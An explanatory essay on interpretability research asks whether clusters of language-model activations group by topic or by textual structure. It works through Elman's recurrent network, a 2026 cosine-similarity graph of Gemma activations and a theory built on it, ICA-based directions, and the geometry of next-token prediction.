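# Do clusters in language-model activations follow topics or the structure of the text?

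## What a cluster of activations is, and what the question asks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. It does this through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces vectors (lists of numbers), called activations, which researchers can record and compare. Over a large body of text, these vectors form clusters rather than spreading out evenly. The texts behind one cluster usually have something in common, but researchers disagree about whether it is mostly their subject or mostly their form.

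### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the model's input into tokens, which are text fragments from a fixed list, such as short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a list of 256,128 tokens, 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Each input token starts as one vector, and each layer then changes it. An activation is the vector for one token after one layer, so a ten-token sentence yields 260 activations in this model, ten for each layer.

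Each layer changes a token's vector by adding to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. In most layers, attention first moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token on the list.

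An activation carries more than its own token. Elhage and colleagues think that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that attention only reaches backwards, so only the last token has access to the whole input. The same vector also has to supply the prediction of the next token. The activation at the colon in "Q:" can hold the colon itself, the subject of the quiz so far, and a strong prediction that a question comes next. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one labelled property from activations, might recover any of these. The distance between two activations combines them all, and whichever takes up the most space will dominate it.

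### Near and far

The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions and is given by cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |a| is the length of a. It ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

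Which activations are nearest neighbours can depend on the measure used. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and take a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). The distance from a to b is 5, and from a to c about 1.4, so c is closer to a by distance. But b is twice a, so their cosine is 1, while the cosine of a and c is 0.96, which makes b closer by cosine.

Both measures can be misleading on real activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the vectors grow roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer, that a few dimensions are outliers, and that the vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point the same way. A cosine of 0.9 between two activations may therefore mean very little. A common remedy is to subtract the mean activation first, which can change the cosine a great deal. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and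 (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted, the cosine is −1.

A cluster is a group of activations that a stated procedure puts together because they lie close to each other. The procedure might be k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of a preset number of cluster means (centroids), or a threshold graph, which links every pair above a chosen similarity. Clusters also depend on where in the network the activations are taken. In a small transformer that adds four-digit numbers, the forum post *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* picks an example, finds its nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance at a chosen stage, and examines what they share. Depending on the stage, the neighbours reveal the selection of the right digits, their sum, or the carry.

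### Concept and constraint

A concept is what a text is about or refers to, such as cats, countries or medicine. A constraint is a limit that layout, genre or grammar puts on what text can come next. Two pieces of text can easily share one without the other. "Which animal purrs?" in a quiz and "The cat had not come home" in a novel share a concept, but the quiz question should be followed by an answer and the novel's sentence by more of the story. The colons after "Q" in a chemistry quiz and a history quiz share a constraint because a question has to follow each, even though the topics differ.

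Subject matter also narrows what comes next. For example, "purr" is more likely on a page about cats than on a page about income tax. But if that counted as a constraint, every concept would be one, and we couldn't use the term to distinguish structure from topic. So "constraint" here means only the narrowing that comes from layout, genre or grammar.

The two quiz colons are also the same token. A cluster of colons from quizzes, clock times and Bible references would follow neither concept nor constraint. Such a cluster is plausible. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) sorts clusters in code models into lexical, syntactic and semantic ones, and finds that many early-layer clusters form around shared lexical properties. Anyone who presents a cluster of "Q:" colons as evidence for constraints should therefore check which clusters contain the other colons.

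In ordinary web text, topic is usually a poor guide to format. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labelled a large crawl of web pages with 24 topics, for subject matter, and 24 formats, for style, intent and venue. The normalized mutual information between the two sets of labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that one label gives no information about the other and 1 means that it determines the other. Some pairs often occur together, such as software development and documentation. But a researcher could still find plenty of web text in which to vary the topic while holding the format fixed, or the reverse.

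The names that researchers give to clusters can leave it unclear whether a cluster follows topic or format. "Legal text" is a common example. In the scheme of Wettig and colleagues, "Crime & Law" is a topic, while "Legal Notices" is a format that includes terms of service, privacy policies and licence agreements. A newspaper report of a burglary trial fits the topic but not the format, while a photo app's privacy policy has the format's stock phrases in their usual order but is about photographs and data. A cluster labelled "legal" could contain either kind of page. Recipes are even harder to separate, because the same scheme lists them under both the topic of food and the format of tutorials.

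### What gets grouped

Studies that bear on the question do not all cluster the same thing, and this accounts for some of the apparent disagreement.

The most direct thing to cluster is the activation of a single token. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, into as many as 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations for each fit. Some regions contain almost only one word, such as "in", across varying contexts. Others contain text on a broad theme, such as movies or emotions. Because each token is assigned separately, the words of one document end up in many clusters.

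Other studies use one vector per text. They may take the activation of the last token, which can reflect all the text before it but is also used to predict the next word. They may instead average over all the tokens, or use a separate embedding model, a network built to give one vector to a whole document. Wettig and colleagues used an embedding model on their web pages and ran k-means with 24 clusters. The clusters matched topic far better than format, with normalized mutual information of 0.46 against 0.13, and raising the number of clusters to 576 barely changed these scores. This result clearly favours concepts for whole-document embeddings, but it gives little guidance about the colon in a quiz, where the vector belongs to one token and is used for one prediction.

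Other studies cluster features. A feature is a direction in activation space associated with a property of the text. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a few features in a large dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped features that activate together and obtained modules that correspond to concepts and relations. One cluster in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is harder to classify. Its three poles are labelled as third-person description, first-person expression and second-person instruction, which looks like a grouping by grammar, but its features include one for charitable donations and one for code syntax.

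Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered tokens by the causes of the model's predictions, which are even further from activations. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they measured how the behaviour of every attention head varies together with the error on that token as the model's weights shift slightly around their trained values. This gives each token a vector with one number per attention head. In their theory, two tokens land close together when they follow their contexts "for similar reasons". In Pythia-14M, a tiny research model, the method found 510 clusters, including words that start sentences, left brackets in multiple-choice answers and commas in lists of email addresses. Much of this is form, but the method somewhat favours a constraint reading because it sorts tokens by why they follow their contexts. The same clusters might not appear among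 the activations, though half of them had a match when Gordon and colleagues compared them with SAE features from a somewhat larger Pythia model.

### Elman's network

The ambiguity predates all of these models. Elman (1990) used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", by filling templates from a vocabulary of 29 words. He joined the sentences into one stream of 27,354 words with no breaks. He encoded each word as 31 bits with only one switched on, a different one for each word, so "cat" was as far from "dog" as from "smash". He then trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. At each step, the network received the current word and its own previous hidden state, which was its only record of earlier words.

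After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the network, ran the words through once more and saved the hidden state at every word. Like a residual-stream activation, each hidden state is a vector that represents a word in context and is used to make a prediction. He averaged the vectors for each word and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages. This method joins the closest items first, then the closest groups, until everything is in a single tree.

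Verbs fell on one branch and nouns on the other. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates. The animates divided further into humans and animals, and the inanimates included one branch for foods and another for breakable things. Neither the input nor the training signal had specified these categories.

Averaging the hidden states creates a problem, which Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman then clustered all the individual states without averaging them. No occurrence of a word fell on another word's branch, and the tree above the words was the same as before. This answers part of the objection. Running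 the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the tree came from training.

Someone who thinks that clusters follow concepts can cite the tree as evidence. Human, animal and edible are categories of meaning, and Elman writes that the states reflected aspects of the words' meaning as well as their grammatical category.

Someone who thinks that clusters follow constraints can also quote Elman. He describes the states as reflecting "facts about the possible sequential ordering of the inputs", and word sequences were the network's only input. The templates put foods after "eat" and breakable things after "smash". When Elman replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the frozen network, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. This doesn't answer Plate, because "zog" comes after exactly the words that "man" came after. Within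 the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly sat apart from those at the end. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained the same type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar, where the symbols refer to nothing. The hidden states still clustered, and the clusters encoded the information from earlier in the string that was relevant to predicting the rest. Clusters can evidently form without concepts, but this leaves open what happens when the text has them.

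Elman's tree cannot settle the matter because of a confound, a second property that varies with the one under study and could explain the result. In his templates, the kind of thing a noun refers to determines which slots it can fill, so both readings predict nearly the same tree. However, the simplest constraint reading does not easily explain why foods and breakable things sit on separate branches. Both end their sentences in the templates, so much the same words follow them, but different verbs precede them. Elman allowed some words to belong to several categories, so the words that follow may match less closely than the templates suggest. Even so, the separate branches are a reason to distinguish what can come next from what came just before.

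The same competing interpretations apply to present-day models, on much messier text. On the concept view, activations cluster mainly by what the text is about, so activations for cats in a quiz lie near those for cats in a novel. On the constraint view, they cluster mainly by what layout, genre and grammar allow to come next, so activations for "Q:" in a chemistry quiz lie near those for "Q:" in a history quiz. On the mixed view, both kinds of cluster occur, and which kind a researcher finds depends on the layer's depth and the clustering method.

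## The claim that clusters follow constraints: the 2026 cosine-graph result

The most striking evidence for the constraint view came on 9 June 2026, when Sida Liu, an independent researcher, published a research note, *Normalization makes activation geometry imaginable*. Liu grouped about a million activations by cosine similarity. The groups were things like colons after the letter "Q", rather than topics like mammals or countries. In *Activation Manifolds as Admissibility Fields*, Flyxion (2026) built a general theory on this result, in which activations lie close together when the same kinds of text can follow them. Flyxion self-published the manuscript, which has not been peer-reviewed. The figures given here for Liu's graph are those Flyxion reports.

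### How Liu built the graph

Liu took activations of 2,304 numbers each from a Gemma model and divided each by its length, leaving only its direction. In the two-number example used earlier, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), while (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6). Distance and cosine then give the same nearest neighbours, because for vectors a and b of length 1, |a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

Flyxion defends this step by noting that each layer rescales the incoming vector to a standard size before doing its calculation, and concludes that later layers respond only to direction. That conclusion is too strong, because the layer adds its output to the original vector, not to the rescaled one, so the same output turns a long vector less than a short one. For example, adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding (0, 1) to (10, 0) turns it by about 6. Still, the step probably didn't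 remove the concepts before Liu looked for them. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, a study of controlling models by editing their activations, found that concepts lie mainly in an activation's direction, although its length affects how well the edits work.

Liu then linked every pair of activations whose cosine exceeded a threshold and split the graph into connected components, which are sets of points that can all be reached from each other along the links. Two members of a component need not be similar. With a threshold of 0.9, four vectors at angles of 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees form one component because each has a cosine of 0.94 with the next, even though the first and last have a cosine of only 0.5.

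Flyxion gives neither the threshold nor the layer, and doesn't mention subtracting the mean activation first. Without that subtraction, even a threshold that sounds strict might link tokens that have little to do with each other.

### What the components contained

One component held about 826,000 activations, or 83% of the total. The other 174,000 or so were in many smaller components, some of them single activations with no links. The second-ranked component had 276 members, and every one was a colon after "Q".

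Flyxion lists eight other kinds of component:

- headers of copyright notices
- patent headings such as "Field of the Invention"
- legal citations
- software licences such as the GNU General Public License
- commands and delimiters in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics
- escape sequences and punctuation in JSON, a format for storing data
- indentation in the programming language Go
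- the blocks at the top of Java files that import other code

At least one of these formats also appears in another model, using another method. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has an SAE feature from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that an automatic labeller describes as firing on patent headings, with "Field of the Invention" among its examples. This is enough to show that the patent format has its own direction, but one feature from a dictionary of about 131,000 is far too little evidence that formats matter more than topics.

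### Why Flyxion reads them as constraints

Patents cover engineering, chemistry, biology and software, so their section headings have no subject in common, and clustering by subject would not explain why they group together. The colons in the second-ranked component are stronger evidence that clusters follow structure. Being the same token can't be the only reason they group together, because the component contains no colons from clock times, web addresses or ordinary sentences.

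On Flyxion's reading, the members of each group share a narrow range of continuations. A question follows "Q:", a description in the stock language of patents follows a patent heading, and one import line usually follows another. Flyxion generalises from this, arguing that an activation matters only through what it contributes to later predictions, so two activations that lead to the same predictions are functionally the same state.

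The general claim has a formal version. Let R(a) be the distribution of possible futures from activation a, and let D measure how far apart two such distributions are. Flyxion conjectures that

if D(R(a), R(b)) ≤ ε, then |a − b| ≤ f(ε),

where a and b have length 1, and f is a function that increases with ε and equals 0 when ε is 0. In words, activations with similar futures end up close together.

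Liu's graph shows at most that activations in the same cluster have similar futures. Flyxion conjectures the converse, that activations with similar futures are close together, which doesn't follow. Flyxion concedes that the evidence "motivates the conjecture but does not yet establish it", and proposes a test. If researchers found many pairs of activations that had nearly identical continuations but were systematically far apart, the conjecture would be false, and something other than the future would have to explain the distances.

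However, no experiment could produce that outcome under Flyxion's definition of R. R(a) is a distribution over sequences of future activations, and every sequence begins with a, so two activations that are far apart always have different futures. Flyxion suggests the Wasserstein distance as one measure for D. This is roughly how far one distribution has to be moved to turn it into the other. Since the starting points alone have to move from a to b, D can never be smaller than |a − b|, and the conjecture holds with f(ε) = ε for any model, including an untrained one. A real test would have to compare the text that can follow, for instance through the model's probabilities for the next several tokens. Flyxion probably has this in mind, because the description of the proposed test uses the term "continuation distributions".

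Flyxion also makes two predictions that someone could check this way. Similarity of futures should predict the distance between activations better than similarity of meaning does, and tokens in the same component should have more similar continuations than their meanings would suggest. Flyxion reports no measurements for either. So even the weaker claim, that activations in the same cluster have similar futures, rests on reading the text and judging what could come next.

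That judgement covers two rather different situations. In the middle of the GNU licence, the next word is almost certain. After "Q:", the text should be a question, but the wording is wide open, and it could begin with "How", "Is" or the name of a camera. Measuring how widely the model spreads its probabilities in each case would show whether "a narrow range of continuations" describes both.

### How much the numbers support

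The 276 colons make up 0.03% of the activations. If the components are ranked by size, only the giant one can have more than 276 activations, so Flyxion can't be right that the mid-sized ones range from "hundreds to thousands." The ranking might use another criterion, but none is given in the manuscript.

Suppose the largest component after the giant one does contain 276 activations. If each of the nine kinds that Flyxion names is a single component, together they hold at most 2,484 activations, about 0.25% of the data. The 174,000 activations outside the giant component would have to fill at least 631 components. Flyxion doesn't describe most of these components or explain how the named ones were chosen, so readers can't tell whether the named ones are typical.

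The giant component is a bigger problem for the argument. Flyxion calls it "too large to be interpretable as a single cluster" and treats it as general language, which is where a researcher would look for concepts. Suppose 500 activations about mammals lie closer to each other than to anything else in the sample. If just one of them passes the threshold with a sentence about farming, and that sentence links to one about the weather, all 500 become part of the giant component. The lack of a separate mammal component is therefore weak evidence that activations about mammals don't cluster.

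Components show which activations are disconnected from the rest, and near-verbatim repetition can easily cause this. They provide little evidence about what determines the distances among the other 83%.

The sizes of the smaller components roughly follow a power law, meaning that their frequency falls as a fixed power of size. In percolation theory, which studies how networks join up as links are added, this pattern appears near the point where a giant component first forms, so Flyxion suggests that Liu's threshold is near that point. But in the standard models, the largest component holds only a tiny share of a large network at that point, and here it holds 83%. The manuscript also gives no fitted exponent. It seems more likely that the threshold was loose enough to join most of the data, in which case a stricter one might break the giant component into pieces that follow topic, format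 or both.

Even the colons may cluster because of what comes before them rather than what comes after, since every one follows "Q". Plate made the same objection to Elman's tree, and in a present-day model the effect can be exact. Attention reaches only backwards, so two documents that open with "Q:" have the same vector at the colon, whatever question comes next. A few hundred such documents would produce a component at any threshold. Flyxion says that the 276 colons come from many documents and topics, but gives no counts and doesn't say where in the documents they occur.

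One could separate the effects of past and future by keeping the future fixed and changing the past. The colon in "Question:" has nearly the same future as the colon in "Q:". A million tokens of varied text would probably include some "Question:" colons, but the component contains none. This is only slight evidence against the idea that similar futures are enough to bring activations together, because the "Question:" colons might lie just beyond the threshold, and nobody can say how far away that is without knowing the threshold.

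Other researchers may be able to rebuild a graph of this kind at several thresholds and examine what the giant component contains. Liu's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a dataset they could use, whose name describes a million activations from GPT, Gemma and Qwen models.

### Directions instead of groups

Flyxion presents Liu's graph as one of three independent results that support the same conclusion. The other two are a study called ICA Lens and a method for training models that generate video. The video work doesn't cluster text, and ICA Lens isn't independent of the graph, because Liu is one of its two authors and, like the graph, it starts by scaling activations to length 1. But ICA Lens used several models and involved far more checking, so it is a better guide than the graph to what activations contain.

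In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis (ICA) to look for directions in activation space. ICA is a classical method for separating mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. A mixture of many independent signals tends to follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, so the directions in which the data look least Gaussian are good candidates for the original signals. Liu and Han expected interpretable directions to look non-Gaussian because such directions respond strongly to a few tokens and barely to the rest.

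The procedure scales each activation to length 1, subtracts the mean, and then "whitens" the data, making the coordinates uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. The result is a table Z with one row per activation. ICA then searches for a rotation W that makes the columns of S = ZWᵀ as non-Gaussian as possible. Each column of S contains the scores of all the activations on one direction, so every activation has a score on every direction. Scores can be positive or negative.

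A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and large when a few values are extreme. Take an idealised direction that scores 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on all others. Its excess kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6,

which comes to about 5 if the direction responds to one token in ten, and about 95 if it responds to one in a hundred.

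Flyxion argues that ICA should favour constraints. According to the manuscript, a direction for question-and-answer boundaries responds to very few tokens, while a direction for general meaning responds moderately to many and so looks more Gaussian. That may be true of a very broad topic. But the kurtosis of an idealised direction depends only on how rare its property is, so if passages about volcanoes were as rare as patent headings, a direction for either would have the same kurtosis.

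Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 Small (2019) and two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they used a million activations from random positions in Pile-10k, a sample of a large mixed text collection. They cut documents off at 1,024 tokens and ran the model on all the text before each sampled token, so each activation reflects its context.

Standard ICA software often fails on data like these. On GPT-2 Small, it produced an acceptable fit for only 2 of the 12 layers. Scaling the activations to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting a fit once 95% of the directions had settled raised it to 10.

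### How much context a direction needs

Liu and Han also introduced the effective receptive field, a measure of how much preceding text a direction needs before it responds. Flyxion's manuscript describes the calculation, which starts by selecting, for each direction, the tokens with scores above half the maximum, ignoring sign. It then runs the model on each selected token alone, on that token and the one before it, and so on up to eleven tokens. The token's field is the length of the shortest stretch at which the direction is again among the 15 strongest and has its original sign. The direction's field is the average over its selected tokens.

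For example, a direction that responds to any colon would have a field of 1 token, and one that responds only to colons after "Q" would have a field of about 2. A direction that responds only deep inside a long list of questions might need more than eleven tokens, in which case the test would not recover it.

In all three models, shallow layers have mostly short fields and deeper layers have more long ones, but the change is gradual. According to the ICA Lens project's web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, even early layers have some directions that depend on context, late layers still have many that respond to a single token, and the longest fields often occur in the middle layers.

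The most non-Gaussian directions also tend to need the least context. Flyxion reports rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 for the three models. This casts some doubt on another of the manuscript's predictions, that the most non-Gaussian directions mark the sharpest boundaries between kinds of continuation. Flyxion accepts that the prediction would fail if those directions turned out to mark arbitrary differences between words. The short contexts make that more likely but don't prove it, because "import (" is also short and does limit what can follow.

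The effective receptive field alone can't show whether a direction represents a concept or a constraint, because it measures how much of the past the direction depends on. A direction for the word "cat" and a direction for an opening bracket could both have a field of 1, and a story's subject can take as many words to establish as a document's layout. ICA Lens' *Future projects*, the project's list of open problems, calls the measure a heuristic that still needs theory and robustness tests.

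### What the ICA directions respond to

To label each direction, people read its highest-scoring examples and proposed a description of what it responded to. They then wrote new sentences that should trigger the direction and matched sentences that should not. If the scores didn't fit, they had to revise the label. ICA Lens links to cases from an audit of 150 randomly chosen directions. Random selection is an advantage over the list of components in Flyxion's manuscript, where only the most recognisable groups may have been named.

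Liu and Han report directions for word form, local syntax, phrase templates, discourse context, the senses of ambiguous words, and repetition over long stretches of text. The project page adds topics. Several of these are clearly matters of form, so the study supports the view that models represent constraints, but not the idea that they represent only constraints.

The published labels include both constraints and topics. A direction in layer 22 of Qwen 3.5 2B Base responds to "either … or" and "whether … or", which is a constraint in the strictest sense, since "either" usually requires a later "or". One in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B responds to narratives centred on women, which is a topic. One in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small is labelled "conditional repetition", which fits neither category well. Each has a fairly close match among published SAE features, with cosines of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.75 respectively,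 so these directions are unlikely to be accidents of ICA.

In a more detailed example, Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a passage that used the word "bank" for both financial institutions and the edges of rivers. At each occurrence, the activation had high scores on a mixture of directions, some for the word itself and others for syntax, meaning, position or wider context. In a sentence about money, some scores also varied smoothly across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". These words all relate to finance, but they play different grammatical roles, and different words can come after them. For example, "withdraw" might lead to "money", and "cash" might end the sentence.

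Flyxion counts this same example as evidence for constraints, arguing that ICA finds "contextual, constraint-tracking features". But that stretches "constraint" to include subject matter. If constraints are limited to layout, genre and grammar, the example is evidence against the manuscript's claim that ICA directions correspond to "modes of textual constraint rather than to object categories or named concepts".

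Benchmark results also suggest that the directions represent more than format. Liu and Han trained small classifiers to sort texts into known classes using the scores from a few ICA directions at a time. These classifiers did about as well as ones trained on features from public SAEs, although there were far fewer ICA directions to choose from. Setting a few relevant ICA scores to zero also disrupted the intended class more cleanly than zeroing SAE features did. However, texts in different classes can also differ in format, so these results don't prove that the directions represent subject matter.

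None of this measures how much of a typical activation reflects form and how much reflects subject, and the mixture may depend on the text. A collection full of code, patents and licences contains many formats that ICA can find. Liu's page on Hugging Face now lists ICA fits for a larger Qwen model and for UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, so researchers should be able to compare the labels across corpora.

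The two studies may disagree less than Flyxion's account suggests, because the graph puts each activation in exactly one component, while ICA can give the same activation high scores on several directions. The colon in a chemistry quiz, for example, can score high for both question-and-answer layout and chemistry. If both features are present, a graph that isolates such colons by their layout won't show the chemistry, and a graph that leaves them in the giant component won't show either feature.

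## Why next-token training could group texts by what follows them

The way language models learn gives a reason to expect groups like the "Q:" colons in Liu's graph. At each token, training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Under some simplifying assumptions, the vector that does this best depends only on what comes next. Two contexts with the same continuations then get the same vector, whatever their topics. ("Context" here means all the text up to and including the current token.)

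### The argument

The last step in the model is a matrix W, with one row w_z for each token z on the list. If a context has the final vector h, token z gets the score w_z · h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q(z) = exp(w_z · h) / Σ_v exp(w_v · h).

Suppose that token z really follows this context with probability p(z). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(z) over the tokens that follow. Now hold W fixed, let h take any value, and add a small penalty on its squared length. The best h is the one that minimises

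F(h) = log Σ_v exp(w_v · h) − (Σ_z p(z) w_z) · h + (λ/2)|h|²,

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term never curves downwards, the second is linear, and the third curves upwards in every direction. Their sum is therefore strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with exactly one lowest point. The context enters the formula only through the probabilities p(z), so if a chemistry quiz and a history quiz have the same probabilities after "Q:", they have the same best h.

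Near-matches work in a similar way. At the lowest point the slope is zero, which gives

λh = Σ_z (p(z) − q(z)) w_z.

Because of the penalty, F also curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction. It follows that the best vectors for two contexts a and b satisfy

|h_a − h_b| ≤ |Σ_z (p_a(z) − p_b(z)) w_z| / λ.

So a small change in the probabilities can move the vector only a little. Flyxion conjectured something like this for whole continuations of a text. The result is a theorem for the next token alone when the vectors can take any value.

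In a small example, a language has only three tokens, "What", "Which" and "The". W is the identity matrix, so each of h's three entries is one token's score, and λ is 0.1.

| Context | What | Which | The | Best vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: colon after "Q" in a chemistry quiz | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.50, 0.50, −1.00) |
| B: colon after "Q" in a history quiz | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.50, 0.50, −1.00) |
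| C: start of a chapter in a chemistry textbook | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.50, −1.00, 0.50) |

With these settings, the zero-slope condition becomes h = 10(p − q). The vector for A produces the probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Subtracting these from the true probabilities and multiplying by ten gives the same vector. The penalty keeps "The" at 10%; without it, the vector would grow without limit as that probability approached zero.

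A and B have the same vector even though their topics differ. A and C are both about chemistry, but their vectors are 2.12 apart and have a cosine of −0.5. If the history quiz used "What" 60% of the time and "Which" 40%, its vector would be (0.68, 0.31, −1.00), only 0.26 from the chemistry quiz's vector.

### What the argument leaves out

A real network can't set each vector independently. It computes all of them from the text with the same weights, so contexts with different words have to reach similar vectors through different intermediate computations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost every possible setting of the weights, two different prompts give different final vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends this result to the models' output probabilities. Both results treat the weights as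 real numbers with unlimited precision, and neither gives a minimum distance between the vectors, so two vectors could still be extremely close.

The argument also applies only to the last layer, because W acts only on the final vector. The layer used for Liu's graph is unknown, so the argument may not apply to it.

Finally, the argument covers only the prediction of the next token. When the model processes later tokens, attention lets it use the vectors that earlier layers computed for the current token. Training can therefore shape those vectors to help predict tokens much later in the text.

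### When the output matrix is learned too

Training also changes W, which was fixed in the earlier argument. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) kept the freely chosen vectors but optimised them together with W, then let the penalty shrink towards zero to approximate very long training. The joint problem is no longer convex, but they could still work out how its solutions behave as the penalty shrinks.

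The vectors grow without limit while their directions stabilize. The final direction depends only on which tokens can follow a context, not on how often each one does. Contexts with the same set of possible next tokens reach a cosine of 1, so the vectors for the 60/40 quiz and the 50/50 quiz would point the same way. A separate part of the solution, which stays finite, encodes the frequencies, so the model can still predict them correctly.

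For contexts whose sets differ, Zhao and Behnia's group offer a rule of thumb. Let n_a and n_b be the number of tokens that can follow each context, n_ab the number that can follow both, and V the number of tokens on the list. The similarity of the two vectors is roughly

n_ab − n_a n_b / V.

In the three-token language, this gives −1/3 for A with C and 2/3 for each with itself. The cosine between A and C is therefore −0.5, as in the worked example.

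They tested the theory on a four-layer transformer and a simplified set of children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. After they trained it to nearly the lowest possible loss, the cosines between its vectors closely resembled the predicted pattern. However, the proofs assume that vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The test model met this condition, with 128 entries for 104 words, but large models are far from meeting it. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has more than a hundred tokens for every entry.

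### Cats and dogs have similar continuations too

This argument also predicts clusters by topic, so it doesn't support the constraint view alone. "Sat", "slept" and "was" can all follow both "The cat" and "The dog", so those two contexts should be close together too. Animals would then cluster for the same reason that colons do.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used the same theory to explain concepts. They built a small dataset from the template "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]" and made a table of which subjects can follow which attributes. They then applied singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one explains. The strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals. In a trained model, the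 vectors for words and contexts clustered by the same distinctions. The theory also predicts that models learn the strongest patterns first.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) reports a related result for the vectors of the tokens themselves. In an artificial language with 48 types of token, a model trained only to predict the next token recovered the groups of related tokens, and its groupings improved as its predictions became more accurate.

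The sentences about organisms all have the same layout, so layout could not have produced the clusters there. If a corpus varied the layout but kept to one topic, the same mathematics should produce clusters based on layout. The argument uses only the probabilities p(z), regardless of whether grammar or subject matter produced them. Evidence that clusters follow continuations is therefore not enough to show that they follow constraints.

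The two views predict different clusters when contexts share a topic but have different continuations, like the quiz question and the novel's sentence about cats. The argument supports the constraint view in these cases, at least for the last layer.

We might also expect layout to have larger effects than topic, though the argument is rough. The maximum distance between two vectors depends on how much probability moves from some tokens to others. A change of layout can move nearly all of it, as between the colon in "Q:" and the colon in "12:", while a change of topic within ordinary prose often leaves much of it on common words such as "the" and "of". The actual distances could be smaller than the maximum.

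### Contexts that never repeat

A more basic problem with the theory is that most contexts don't have a distribution of next tokens to learn from. A passage of several hundred words will usually occur once in the training data, with one next token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis point out in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) that in this case the theory predicts neither concept clusters nor constraint clusters. Contexts with the same next token should merge, and contexts with different next tokens should end up equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse, after a similar effect in image classifiers.

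To see how structure could arise anyway, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial languages. The simplest had 800 inputs, each made up of an identification number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, the final vectors grouped by shared colour and shape, almost perfectly in some models. With much longer training, this grouping faded and the vectors moved towards equal spacing. The results were similar for a simple sentence template and, less completely, for a language of nested brackets.

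The early groups can't come from shared next tokens, because inputs labelled "red circle" and "red square" never have the same output. But those inputs contain the same colour words, so Plate's objection to Elman's tree also applies here.

These models saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas large models see most of their text once and may never reach the late stage. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) looked for collapse in 14 real models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study took activations from a late layer on Wikipedia text, grouped them by the token that actually came next, and divided their variance into three parts. In all but one of the models, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. Another 4–13% separated tokens within the same broad category, and 4–12% separated the categories.

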